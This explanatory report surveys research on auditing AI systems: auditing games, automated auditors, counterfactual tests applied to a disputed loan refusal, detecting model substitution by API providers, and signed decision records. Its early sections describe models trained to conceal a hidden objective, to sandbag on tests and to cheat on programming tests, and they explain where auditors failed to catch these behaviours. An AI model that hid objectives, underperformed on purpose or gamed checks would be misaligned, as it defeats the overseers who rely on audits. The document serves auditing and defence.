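In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden behaviour and other teams try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran one, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, even where this did not serve the user. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was.

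Three of the four teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). The three successful teams had access to the weights and the training data, while the team limited to an API failed (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). One of the successful techniques used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. Teams identified the objective by examining which features became active (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026, *The Model Organism Lottery*).

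This game varied access to the weights and to the training data together, so it does not show how well a team would have done with weights alone, or with queries and training data. Separating the two effects would take a team with each of those kinds of access. A team with the training data can search it for signs of the behaviour without opening the weights, and here the data included documents that discussed the behaviour directly. People often cite the game as evidence for white-box access, but it supports broader access than a reviewer in the loan case would have, since that reviewer might persuade the provider to open its weights and still never see the training data.

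### Five models and 240 hours

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder game at the UK AI Security Institute with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than the model is able to. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team of three or four people had to identify which ones did. The auditors had access to the weights throughout. They had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine internal activity, then another 80 in which they could also retrain the models.

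The table gives the auditors' stated confidence that each model was sandbagging. An answer counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagger or at most 50% for a harmless model.

| Model | Truth | After 160 hours | After 80 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
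| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The auditors got only Oak right in the first phase, and in the second they got Cedar and Maple right but Oak wrong. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the scoring rule pushed the stated percentages towards the extremes.

Reading transcripts misled the auditors badly. They found nothing suspicious about Cedar and named it as the only model fit for release. An AI agent that helped with the reading flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test as suspicious because it was so close to half. The auditors also suspected Yew because it did worse than they expected from a model of its apparent size. Yew was in fact a copy of a small model they already had as a harmless reference, padded with layers that did nothing. In an earlier 40-hour trial with simpler models, transcript reading had caught one of two sandbaggers with no false alarms, so the method can work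 when the signs of sandbagging are crude.

Prompting was no more reliable. The auditors looked for instructions that raised a model's score by a surprising amount, but irrelevant instructions sometimes raised harmless models' scores just as much.

The auditors also used linear probes, which are simple formulas, fitted to examples, that turn a network's internal activity into a score, in this case for deception. Cedar scored high on many tasks, more consistently than any other model. This was the best evidence from the first phase, but the auditors did not trust it enough to act on it. They had some reason for doubt, because harmless phrasing habits triggered the probes in Baobab, and Maple scored high only because the auditors had compared it with too narrow a set of ordinary conversations. The probes failed a validation check on Oak, and the auditors rightly ignored them there.

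Retraining worked best. The auditors took one correct worked answer to a test question, trained the model on it repeatedly and tested it again. Cedar's scores jumped, roughly in line with how much it had been sandbagging. The auditors ran out of time to try this on Yew, or on the hacking challenges where Oak sandbagged. A later test showed that retraining would have raised Oak's score on those challenges by 35 percentage points. But retraining also raised Baobab's score on the science test by 10 points, so the auditors remained suspicious of a harmless model. The reference model made a similar gain on another test.

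The game involved one team of auditors and ten models, including those in the trial, so it cannot be used to estimate general error rates. It does show that a competent team with access to the weights still got four out of five answers wrong. Retraining tests for hidden ability, which is rarely the issue in a disputed decision. If a reviewer trained the bank's model on an example in which the applicant is approved, the model would probably approve the applicant, but that would not help explain the March refusal.

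### Hundreds of repeated searches

Human teams are expensive, and they cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. AuditBench replaces them with an AI agent. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts for each model and configuration, with up to ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt succeeded if at least one guess was correct.

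The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with chat alone. The three best tools were all black-box, and each used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. Success rose to 58.0% with the tool that had the audited model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, 53.2% with the one that had it write the user's next message, and 51.6% with the one that supplied the first words of its answer.

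The effect of white-box tools depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. The five tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, made almost no difference on another, and lowered it by about 4 points on the two groups with the stronger training against confession. Extra information lowered success when it sent the agent after false leads. One tool altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, but models then admitted to faults they did not have, and success with that tool fell to 22.3%. In other runs, the agent failed to use good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder identified features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles.

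This is fairly strong evidence against the assumption that an auditor with weights will beat one without. However, Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think a more capable agent might make better use of the tools. The most successful black-box methods also need control over the raw text that enters the model, which an ordinary chat service may not offer, so a reviewer with a standard customer account might do little better than the 35.5%.

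AuditBench also can't show how often auditors raise false alarms, because every model in it has something to find. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, a 2026 paper, tested an AI auditor that was allowed to conclude that a model had no hidden behaviour. The auditor examined an ordinary Llama model with nothing planted in it. It reached the correct conclusion about half the time when the model was given either of two sets of instructions, but only 8% of the time when a third set forbade the model to deny having goals. When the auditor was wrong, it usually invented a vague goal, such as maximising user engagement.

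### Questions that need weights and questions that do not

Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make and how many of the audited model's internal layers they could see. One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries and a larger auditor reduced the error much more than internal access did, which makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs.

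A second task supports one of Casper's arguments. The auditor had to detect a developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. Several kinds of internal access each improved detection.

The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. The score is the chance that the auditor rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5. Auditors with 3,000 transcripts but no access to internal layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of auditors with 100 transcripts and one layer. Auditors with both 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98. Auditors with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds, and on one kind some did no better than guessing.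 A reviewer could therefore validate a lie detector carefully on one kind of lie and still have little reason to trust it on a real case, where the lie may be of another kind.

Queries may be all an auditor needs for small prediction models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict the outcome of a stroke, for example by reversing the effect of a risk factor. They mixed these with eight clean models. Using only queries, GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A purpose-written script found all 24. Giving Astra the weights of two clean networks made its description of them barely more accurate.

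The same auditor raised far too many concerns. A program could check 1,089 of the problems it reported, and 60% of those failed the check. Most of the reports that failed described something real but small, but the program found no basis for 15% of the 1,089. The auditor also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models.

A companion paper, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), explains why the weights added so little. Astra recovered planted relationships from networks of up to 38,401 weights whenever it could run calculations, whether it could see the weights or only query the network. When it had to read printed weights without running code, it did well at 353 weights and became unreliable at 3,457. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports a similar weakness in Claude Opus 5.5, which tended to name familiar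 image collections even for networks trained on something else. A reviewer who lacks the computers to run a model therefore gets little use from its weights file. A bank's traditional credit score resembles these stroke models, with a few dozen inputs and one number as output, but a language model that reads whole loan files does not, so the finding may not carry over to it.

### Changing one fact and running the case again

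Auditors can use a counterfactual test to investigate why a model made one particular decision, which none of these games covers. The example below applies one to the loan case, with the applicant's postcode as the suspected cause.

1. The reviewer takes the exact input from the March log, including the system prompt and retrieved documents, and the same model version and settings.
2. The reviewer runs it unchanged 30 times and counts the refusals.
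3. The reviewer changes the postcode and leaves every other word alone.
4. The reviewer runs the edited version 30 times and counts again.
5. The reviewer repeats the procedure with other suspected causes, such as income, and with a change that should not matter, such as the application number.

Suppose 27 of the 30 unchanged runs end in refusal, but only 12 of the 30 runs with the new postcode do. The refusal rate falls from 90% to 40%, and the 95% margin of error on that 50-point difference is about 21 points either way, so chance is a poor explanation. A single run of each version would have given almost no evidence that the postcode affects refusals.

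In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this method. Their software samples 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and an AI investigator picks out odd behaviour and tests 5 to 15 edits to find the cause. Each investigation costs one or two dollars. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, a model with public weights, misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggested a range that the arithmetic did not produce. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

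The example also shows why the reviewer needs the logged input. Two variable names determined whether the error occurred almost every time or almost never. If the log holds only a retrieved document's identifier, and staff have since rewritten the document, the reviewer could find a cause that played no part in March.

The reviewer also needs the same model that made the decision, because hidden influences can differ between models. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on hiring, lending and admissions, and found that the hidden influences on hiring decisions varied from model to model. An experiment on the provider's current version may therefore not explain a decision made by an older one. Access to the right model is not guaranteed. Goyal and colleagues point out that even the outside investigators of OpenAI's July 2026 incident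 could not query the main model involved. The reviewer does not need to hold the weights if the provider has kept the old version and will run it.

A careless edit can spoil the test. If the reviewer changes the postcode but leaves the old town in the address, the model may react to the mismatch. The test can also miss causes that are each sufficient on their own. If low income and high debt would each lead to refusal, correcting only one doesn't change the decision, and the reviewer might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. And the test covers only causes that someone has thought of.

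### Planted behaviour and natural behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity help predict the results of such edits. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed change, and asked whether the change would alter the behaviour. Then they added one of three tools, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games. None improved its predictions, or those of GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

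They attribute this to the difference between planted and natural faults. A planted behaviour often shows up inside the network as something out of place, like a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. When a model naturally misreads a function, the cause is already in the prompt. The tools usually detected both the variable names and the error, but not that the names led to the error. One tool's output included an explicit statement of cause for only 0.6% of the edits that actually changed the behaviour. The tools could read the network's internal activity but not alter it, so the experiment leaves open what a reviewer could learn by intervening inside the network.

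Planted behaviour is still useful because the organisers know the right answer and can count misses and false alarms, which is rarely possible with natural faults. But the games cannot provide a success rate for real audits. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models to show one of three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food. Even when models showed a habit equally often, how well the tools detected it depended heavily on the training method, and detection was often worse when the training resembled normal development. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, likewise found that the training method affects what such tools recover. The games could overstate or understate how well real audits work. Taylor and colleagues note that models trained on purpose to sandbag may be harder to catch than accidental cases, but also easier to restore to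 full performance.

### The model's own reasons

A reviewer who instead reads the model's reasoning, if the bank kept it, could miss a factor that affected the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues found an example in a pair of loan applications with identical finances, one of which had an extra sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other, without giving religion as a reason in either answer. In the rejection it described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, and in the approval it described the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness.

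Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision differed between two versions of an application, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of responses. Arcuschin and colleagues ran each version once, so random token sampling could explain the difference within any single pair. The average over thousands of pairs is much better evidence.

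Models also seem to have no special insight into themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits would change their own answers and each other's, using the same kind of data for both tasks. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. A model's account of its decision therefore deserves about as much trust as a guess by a well-informed outsider. Auditors can use it to choose which facts to change in a counterfactual test, but not as a substitute for the test.

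Companies publish little that would help a reviewer judge how far to trust a particular model's reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that no leading developer releases a comprehensive set of tests on whether a model's written reasoning reflects its actual reasoning process. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different measures.

### From a tendency to one decision

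Suppose a reviewer proves that the bank's model has the religious preference that Arcuschin and colleagues measured, a net 37 extra approvals per thousand applications. This would not show whether this applicant would have been among the 37. The finding may matter a great deal to a regulator, who is concerned with all the applications, while for the applicant it is a reason to run the counterfactual test on the March file.

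Even that test gives only a probability that the postcode made the difference in March. In the earlier example, the refusal rate was 90% with the real postcode and 40% with the other one. In 100 pairs of runs, with the same random draws used for both runs in a pair, those rates would give 90 refusals with the real postcode and 60 approvals with the other. Both outcomes must occur together in at least 50 pairs and at most 60. So between 50 and 60 of the 90 refusals would have been approvals with the other postcode. If the sampled rates are accurate, the chance that the postcode made the difference is therefore between 56% and 67%.

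## Checking which model produced an answer

A counterfactual test on the March file can explain the refusal only if the reviewer runs it on the model that made the decision. The bank's log includes that model's name, but the provider supplied the name and may have run a different model. Researchers call it model substitution when a customer pays for one model and gets answers from a different or cheaper version.

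### How a different model can end up answering

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, list several possible substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a model from another developer, a retrained version, or a compressed copy. Compression, which engineers call quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights fills 140 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight but only 35 at 4 bits, so the provider needs fewer processors to run the compressed copy. The coarser weights shift the token scores, usually slightly. A compressed model will probably agree with the original on clear-cut loan applications and differ on some borderline ones.

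A provider might move requests to another model, most obviously to save money but also when its servers are overloaded, or it might make a mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bug at Anthropic that kept the model from producing its most likely next tokens. Some users who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and the bug went unnoticed for weeks. A log from that period could name the right model and still contain answers that the model would hardly ever give when run properly.

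A provider can also put a newer version behind an old name without telling its customers. Many customers buy through a gateway, a company that sells access to many developers' models through one interface. The gateway chooses where each request goes, and the bank has to rely on what both the gateway and the provider tell it.

In the loan dispute, if a substitute model had refused the applicant, the log would name the wrong model. The bank presumably tested the named model before using it on applicants, but those tests would not cover the substitute. The reviewer might also run the postcode test on the named model, find no effect, and clear the bank, even though the substitute did react to postcodes.

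### Comparing many answers

One answer rarely identifies a model, because a model's answers to the same prompt can vary and other models often give the same answer. The reviewer can learn more by collecting many answers to the same prompts from both the service and a reference copy of the model, such as public weights running on the reviewer's own computers. The reviewer can then test whether the two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same model.

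Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test of this kind for text. It takes two answers to the same prompt, lines them up, and counts the positions at which they have the same token or character. The distance between the service and the reference is then

(average agreement within the reference answers) + (average agreement within the service's answers) − 2 × (average agreement between the two sets)

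If one model produced both sets, answers agree about as much across the sets as within them, and the distance is close to zero, differing only by chance. To find out how large chance differences get, the reviewer can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the reviewer flags the service, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm.

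A test's power is the chance that it catches a real difference. Gao and colleagues measured power on models they had compressed or otherwise altered. With 250 answers from each of the two models being compared, ten for each of 25 prompts, the median power was 77.4%. Complete swaps between models were easier to catch, except within the Llama family, where power was about 75% for some pairs.

### When the provider diverts only some requests

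A provider could send most requests to the named model and only a share *q* to a cheaper one. This makes output comparison far more expensive, as a simplified test that looks only at verdicts shows. Suppose the named model refuses a borderline test application 60% of the time, and the cheaper model refuses it 80% of the time. The service then refuses it with probability 0.6 + 0.2q, so the reviewer has to detect a gap of 0.2q. With *n* answers, the observed refusal rate has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of √(0.6 × 0.4 / n), or about 0.49/√n. If the reviewer wants the gap to be three standard errors wide,

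0.2q = 3 × 0.49/√n, so n ≈ 54/q²

Full diversion takes about 54 answers to detect, and 10% diversion takes about 5,400, or 100 times as many. Both numbers roughly double if the reviewer doesn't know the 60% figure and has to estimate it from an equal number of reference answers.

The test by Gao and colleagues follows the same rule. Its distance is a squared quantity, so diverting a tenth of the requests rather than all of them reduces the distance to a hundredth. Chance variation in the distance is inversely proportional to the number of answers, so the reviewer needs about 100 times as many answers to compensate.

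If a single reply can reveal the substitute, the number of requests needed rises more slowly, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) shows that it grows roughly as 1/q. In the ideal case, every reply from the substitute is recognisable and no honest reply looks like one, so the reviewer needs to receive only one substituted reply. The chance of receiving none falls to 5% after about 3/q requests, by the same formula as for a clean sample of decisions. That is 29 requests at 10% diversion and 299 at 1%.

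Real replies are less clear-cut. IRIS, the method in that paper, requests random numbers or strings, which models produce with characteristic biases. It first samples known models and uses the results to set the number of requests before contacting the suspect service. For pairs of models different enough to qualify, it detected diversion of 30% of requests in 85% of trials on average, with false alarms in 1.7%.

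### What improved after 2025

Cai and colleagues concluded in 2025 that tests based only on text were weak at detecting when a provider used a compressed version of the model or sent only some requests to a different one, and that a determined provider could defeat them. They considered comparisons of token probabilities stronger, but these require the provider to disclose the probabilities and the reviewer to have a reference copy of the model. They found no software method that was both robust and usable everywhere, and suggested attestation by trusted hardware as an alternative.

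Partial diversion is now easier to detect, at least for models with public weights. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test designed to allow for differences between honest providers, which earlier work had mostly set aside. Providers choose their own temperatures, penalise repeated words and add standing instructions, often without documenting it. These choices tend to shift all the replies together, whereas partial diversion adds a few replies that are very unusual for the named model.

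The test scores each reply under a trusted copy of the model. A token that the model gave probability *p* has a surprise of −log p. At each position the model's probabilities also determine the average surprise to expect and its variance. The score of a whole reply is

u = (total surprise − total expected surprise) / √(total variance)

The reviewer then finds the temperature at which the whole batch's scores are centred on zero, which corrects for most of the legitimate variation. Finally, the reviewer counts the replies that still score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. Mei and colleagues set the threshold by running the named model themselves under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and using the most lenient result. In their four test settings, the threshold allowed between five and eight such replies in 200.

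The method was tested on 26 services offering Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B, two models with public weights. Based on the providers' own descriptions and a short check, all 26 appeared to serve the model they named. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for every service. Real replies from other models were then mixed in to test detection. The table shows the chance of detection after 200 requests when the named model was Qwen3.8-27B, using ordinary settings and replies of up to 400 tokens.

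| Substitute | 5% diverted | 10% diverted | 25% diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Across all 16 combinations of substitute and setting, the median chance of detecting 10% diversion was 99%. Two older tests, including an adapted version of the one by Gao and colleagues, detected no diversion in the settings where Mei and colleagues compared them, with the same allowance for honest variation. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on a graphics processor.

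The last row of the table shows a serious gap. The test would almost always miss this kind of mixture of two releases, which a provider would produce by upgrading only some of its servers. API-TAIL is also a poor test for compression, since services running 4-bit versions nearly always passed on short replies. But it did flag a service that openly adds its own instructions, in 79% of audits on short replies and 99% on long ones.

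The mixtures in these trials were random, so the results do not show how well the test would work against a provider trying to evade it. Cai and colleagues' conclusion on that point still holds, and later work gives it some support by showing that a provider can train a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint.

### What tests of commercial services have found

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. They compared each service with Meta's weights at two levels of precision and failed it only if it differed from both. Eleven services failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's. All those from Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together. Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version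 of one small Llama model differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, did.

The test detects any difference in the output, including one from compression, a watermark or a wrongly implemented setting. The result therefore doesn't show that a third of providers were cheating, although people sometimes quote it that way. At the time, only two of the companies disclosed changes that could affect the output. One of them, Together, reported compressing models and still passed.

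Simpler prompts can also distinguish models. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, a colour or a city. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and their biases differ. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Bruckner used ten such tasks in four languages, repeating each 30 times for most models. The survey took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.

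The answers to these questions form a fingerprint of the model. To measure its reliability, Bruckner split each model's answers in half and tested whether the halves matched each other better than they matched other models' answers. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the test rejected 7.3% of true matches and accepted 7.3% of false ones. That error rate is good for a test that uses so few resources, but it is too high to justify accusing a provider on this evidence alone.

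Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of providers that offered the same model. In ten of these pairs, the two fingerprints were further apart than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Updated weights, permitted compression or stored replies could explain this. In a live comparison, IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs, which its developers attribute to compression and differences in low-level software. A sensitive test can therefore flag two services that both run the named model, so a flag is a reason to question the provider but does not prove substitution.

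The evidence against some resellers is stronger. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer doesn't sell it. They found 17 such services used across 187 research papers. They then fingerprinted eight models at each of three popular resellers. Of these 24, 11 failed to match the named model and three more matched it unusually poorly. At two resellers, the answers sold as GPT-5 most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small model with public weights. In a trial with known models, the fingerprint method wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutes, so its errors are unlikely to explain 11 failures out of 24.

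They also found that Gemini-2.5-flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service but only about 37% through the resellers, even though the fingerprints at all three resellers matched Gemini-2.5-flash. Either the fingerprints were wrong or the resellers were running the right model in a way that badly damaged its answers. A bank would want to know about the wrong answers in either case, so it should test the model's accuracy on its own kind of case as well as the model's identity.

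Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten unnamed commercial gateways in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. They trained a classifier for each model on features of its answers, such as correctness, number of reasoning steps and formatting. They then sent each gateway 55 questions, five times each, and counted how many of the 275 replies the classifier attributed to the named model.

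| Named model | Official service | Lowest gateway | Highest gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 47% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 13% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 55% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 58% | 97% |

The best gateways were about as consistent as the official services. Classifier error can hardly explain a score of 13%, but the scores don't directly show what share of requests was diverted, because a gateway could also change the features the classifier uses by cutting off part of the prompt or adding its own instructions. The figures describe the gateways at one point in time, and because the gateways are anonymous, a bank can't look up its own.

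### Replaying a recorded answer token by token

Unlike output comparison, which looks at a service's typical answers, replay checks the recorded answer itself. Simple replay, in which the reviewer runs the prompt again and looks for identical text, fails because tiny differences in arithmetic can change one token and then everything after it. DiFR (Karvonen et al., November 2025) avoids this problem by checking each recorded token separately.

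The check relies on a method many servers use to pick tokens. The server draws a random number gᵢ for each possible token *i*, multiplies it by the temperature T, adds it to the token's score zᵢ, and picks the token with the highest total, zᵢ + T × gᵢ. If the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, each token is picked with exactly the probability that the usual temperature formula gives it. Anyone with the seed can regenerate the same random numbers. The check has five steps.

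1. The reviewer obtains the recorded prompt and reply, the seed, the settings and a trusted copy of the model.
2. The reviewer feeds the prompt and the whole reply into the trusted copy at once. The model computes the scores at each position from the recorded tokens before it, so a mismatch early in the reply does not spoil the rest of the comparison.
3. The reviewer regenerates the random numbers, adds them to the scores, and finds the token that the trusted copy would have picked at each position.
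4. The reviewer subtracts the recorded token's total from the winning total. The result is zero if the two tokens are the same.
5. The reviewer caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the average with those from runs known to be honest.

Suppose that at one position the trusted copy gives "refuse" a total of 4.4 and "approve" a total of 4.5, but the recorded token is "refuse". Rounding on a different processor could easily cause this gap of 0.1. If the recorded token had a total of 1.5, the gap would be 3.0, and rounding would be a poor explanation. When the provider follows the specification, more than 98% of tokens typically match exactly.

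Karvonen and colleagues measured how well the averages distinguish honest runs from faulty ones using AUC (area under the curve), the same kind of score as the one for lie detectors. Here, AUC is the chance that a random batch of tokens from a compressed model has a higher average gap than one from an honest run, and guessing would score 0.5. These are the results for 4-bit compression of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models.

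| Tokens in the batch | AUC | AUC with under 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.528 | 0.512 |
| 10 | 0.707 | 0.547 |
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The main result is an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. AUC covers every possible alarm threshold, including ones that would wrongly flag many honest providers. The last column considers only thresholds with false alarm rates below 1%, which is closer to what a dispute requires, and 300 tokens are not quite enough by that measure. Smaller faults take more tokens to detect. With the standard averaging, a change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was still hard to detect with 10,000 tokens.

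DiFR may not be able to authenticate an individual 300-token reply, because the experiment tested batches of tokens drawn at random from many replies. The tokens of one reply share a topic and style, so they may be less informative. Karvonen and colleagues recommend batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens for most purposes, and note that such a check covers the batch as a whole, not each reply in it. If the bank's model returned only the word "refuse", replay would provide almost no evidence about compression.

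A second version of the method needs far fewer tokens, but the provider has to save a small compressed summary of the model's internal activity while it runs. The reviewer later compares this summary with the activity in a trusted copy of the model. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999. The summary shows that the named model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it, because a provider could run text from any source through the model and save the resulting activity.

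Customers can already use the first version on public models by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the seed unnecessary. Karvonen and colleagues did this in November 2025 with five providers of Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts and about half a million output tokens for each. Groq's results were close to those of an uncompressed reference, and Silicon Flow's were close to those of an 8-bit version, as each company advertised. Results from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference, so their weights may have been fine. A good result at temperature zero also does not show how a provider handles requests at other settings.

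### Testing the service today and identifying the model in March

If the provider passes all these tests in September, the reviewer has evidence about the service in September, but the provider could have upgraded its software, repaired a fault or changed its suppliers since March. It is equally hard to infer from a failed test in September that the service would have failed in March.

The bank's archive may be more useful than new queries. API-TAIL needs only one reply per prompt and works on ordinary requests, so a reviewer with the model's weights could in principle apply it to a few hundred complete records from March. That would give evidence about the right period, but only for the provider's traffic as a whole, so it would not show whether the applicant's request was diverted.

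For instance, suppose the archive shows that the provider diverted 10% of requests in March. Suppose also that a check on single replies flags half of the substitute's replies and 1% of the named model's. If it flags the applicant's reply, the chance that the substitute wrote it is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 85%

If the check does not flag the reply, the chance falls to about 5%. Either figure could help the reviewer choose a model for the postcode test, but neither shows for certain which model produced the reply.

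Replay can come closer to checking a single decision if the reviewer has the necessary materials. When the weights are public, anyone with suitable computers can attempt it, even years after providers stop offering the model, as long as someone has kept a copy. The reviewer also needs the exact prompt, the settings, the seed and the code that picked the tokens. If the provider openly served an 8-bit version, the trusted copy must also be 8-bit.

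When the weights are closed, the provider can use DiFR to check its own traffic, but the customer cannot. An independent reviewer would need access to the weights or would have to supervise the provider's staff while they ran the replay. Otherwise the customer has to trust the provider's own report. Output comparison has a similar weakness with closed models, because the only available reference is usually the developer's own service. The bank can use that reference to test a reseller. If it buys directly from the developer, it has nothing independent to compare with and can only detect that the service has changed since an earlier date.

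To detect even that, the bank needs answers from the earlier date. It could send the same 25 prompts ten times each on the first of every month and keep the replies. This would usually cost less than a dollar a month. If the provider retires the March version and deletes its weights, nobody can replay the refusal, and those replies and the bank's ordinary logs may be the only remaining evidence of how the model behaved.

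## Tests of signed records, trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

Replaying the March refusal requires the exact prompt, settings, seed and model version, and an ordinary log may lack any of them. The bank could avoid this problem by saving them all in one signed record when it makes the decision. Researchers have published several designs for such records and measured how fast some of them run and what tampering they detect. Others have tested two ways to prove which model ran: trusted hardware, which runs code in an isolated area of a processor, and zero-knowledge proofs.

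### What one record would need to contain

*AIREP* (Abak, 2026) defines a format for signed records of individual AI decisions. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes software that records each action of an AI agent. The table compares both with what a reviewer would need in the loan case.

| Item | Use in the dispute | AIREP | Agent Flight Recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
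| Hash of the weights | Choosing the right model for a replay | No field | Hash of the agent's program only |
| Hash of the system prompt | Confirming the March instructions | No separate field | No separate field |
| Hash of the input | Confirming the applicant's data | Yes | Partly, through earlier tool results |
| Hashes of retrieved documents | Showing whether document 456 has changed | Optional, as attached evidence | Yes |
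| Output | Confirming the recommendation | Yes, as a hash | Proposed action and its result |
| Settings and random seed | Repeating the same random draws | No field | No field |
| Policy version | Finding the rules in force in March | Names the policy, version optional | Yes, for automatic checks |
| Approver | Finding who signed off | No separate field | Yes, with the text the approver saw |
| Time | Ordering events | Independently signed at the highest level | Yes |

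AIREP has an extension area where users can put the missing items, but a record without them is still valid, so a reviewer couldn't rely on them being there. The bank couldn't fill in the first row itself, because only the provider has the weights. The provider would have to send the hash with its reply. Without further evidence, the reviewer would have to trust the provider that the hash is correct, as with the model name in today's logs.

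Someone must also keep the original texts. A hash of document 456 can prove in September that staff have changed the document, but nobody can recover the March version from the hash. AIREP's standard hashes have no random number added, so an outsider could guess a short output such as "refuse".

### Four events that logs often merge

An entry such as "application refused" could mean that the model recommended refusal, that the bank's software ordered a letter, or that the letter went out. AIREP has a separate type of record for each stage. A Decision record contains the verdict, and a Control record reports that someone sent or received an instruction. An Execution record contains the executing system's account of what it did, and an Effect record contains what someone observed afterwards. The format also has separate hashes for the action authorised and the action carried out. If the loan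 officer approved a letter that gave a reason but the mailing system sent one without a reason, the two hashes would differ.

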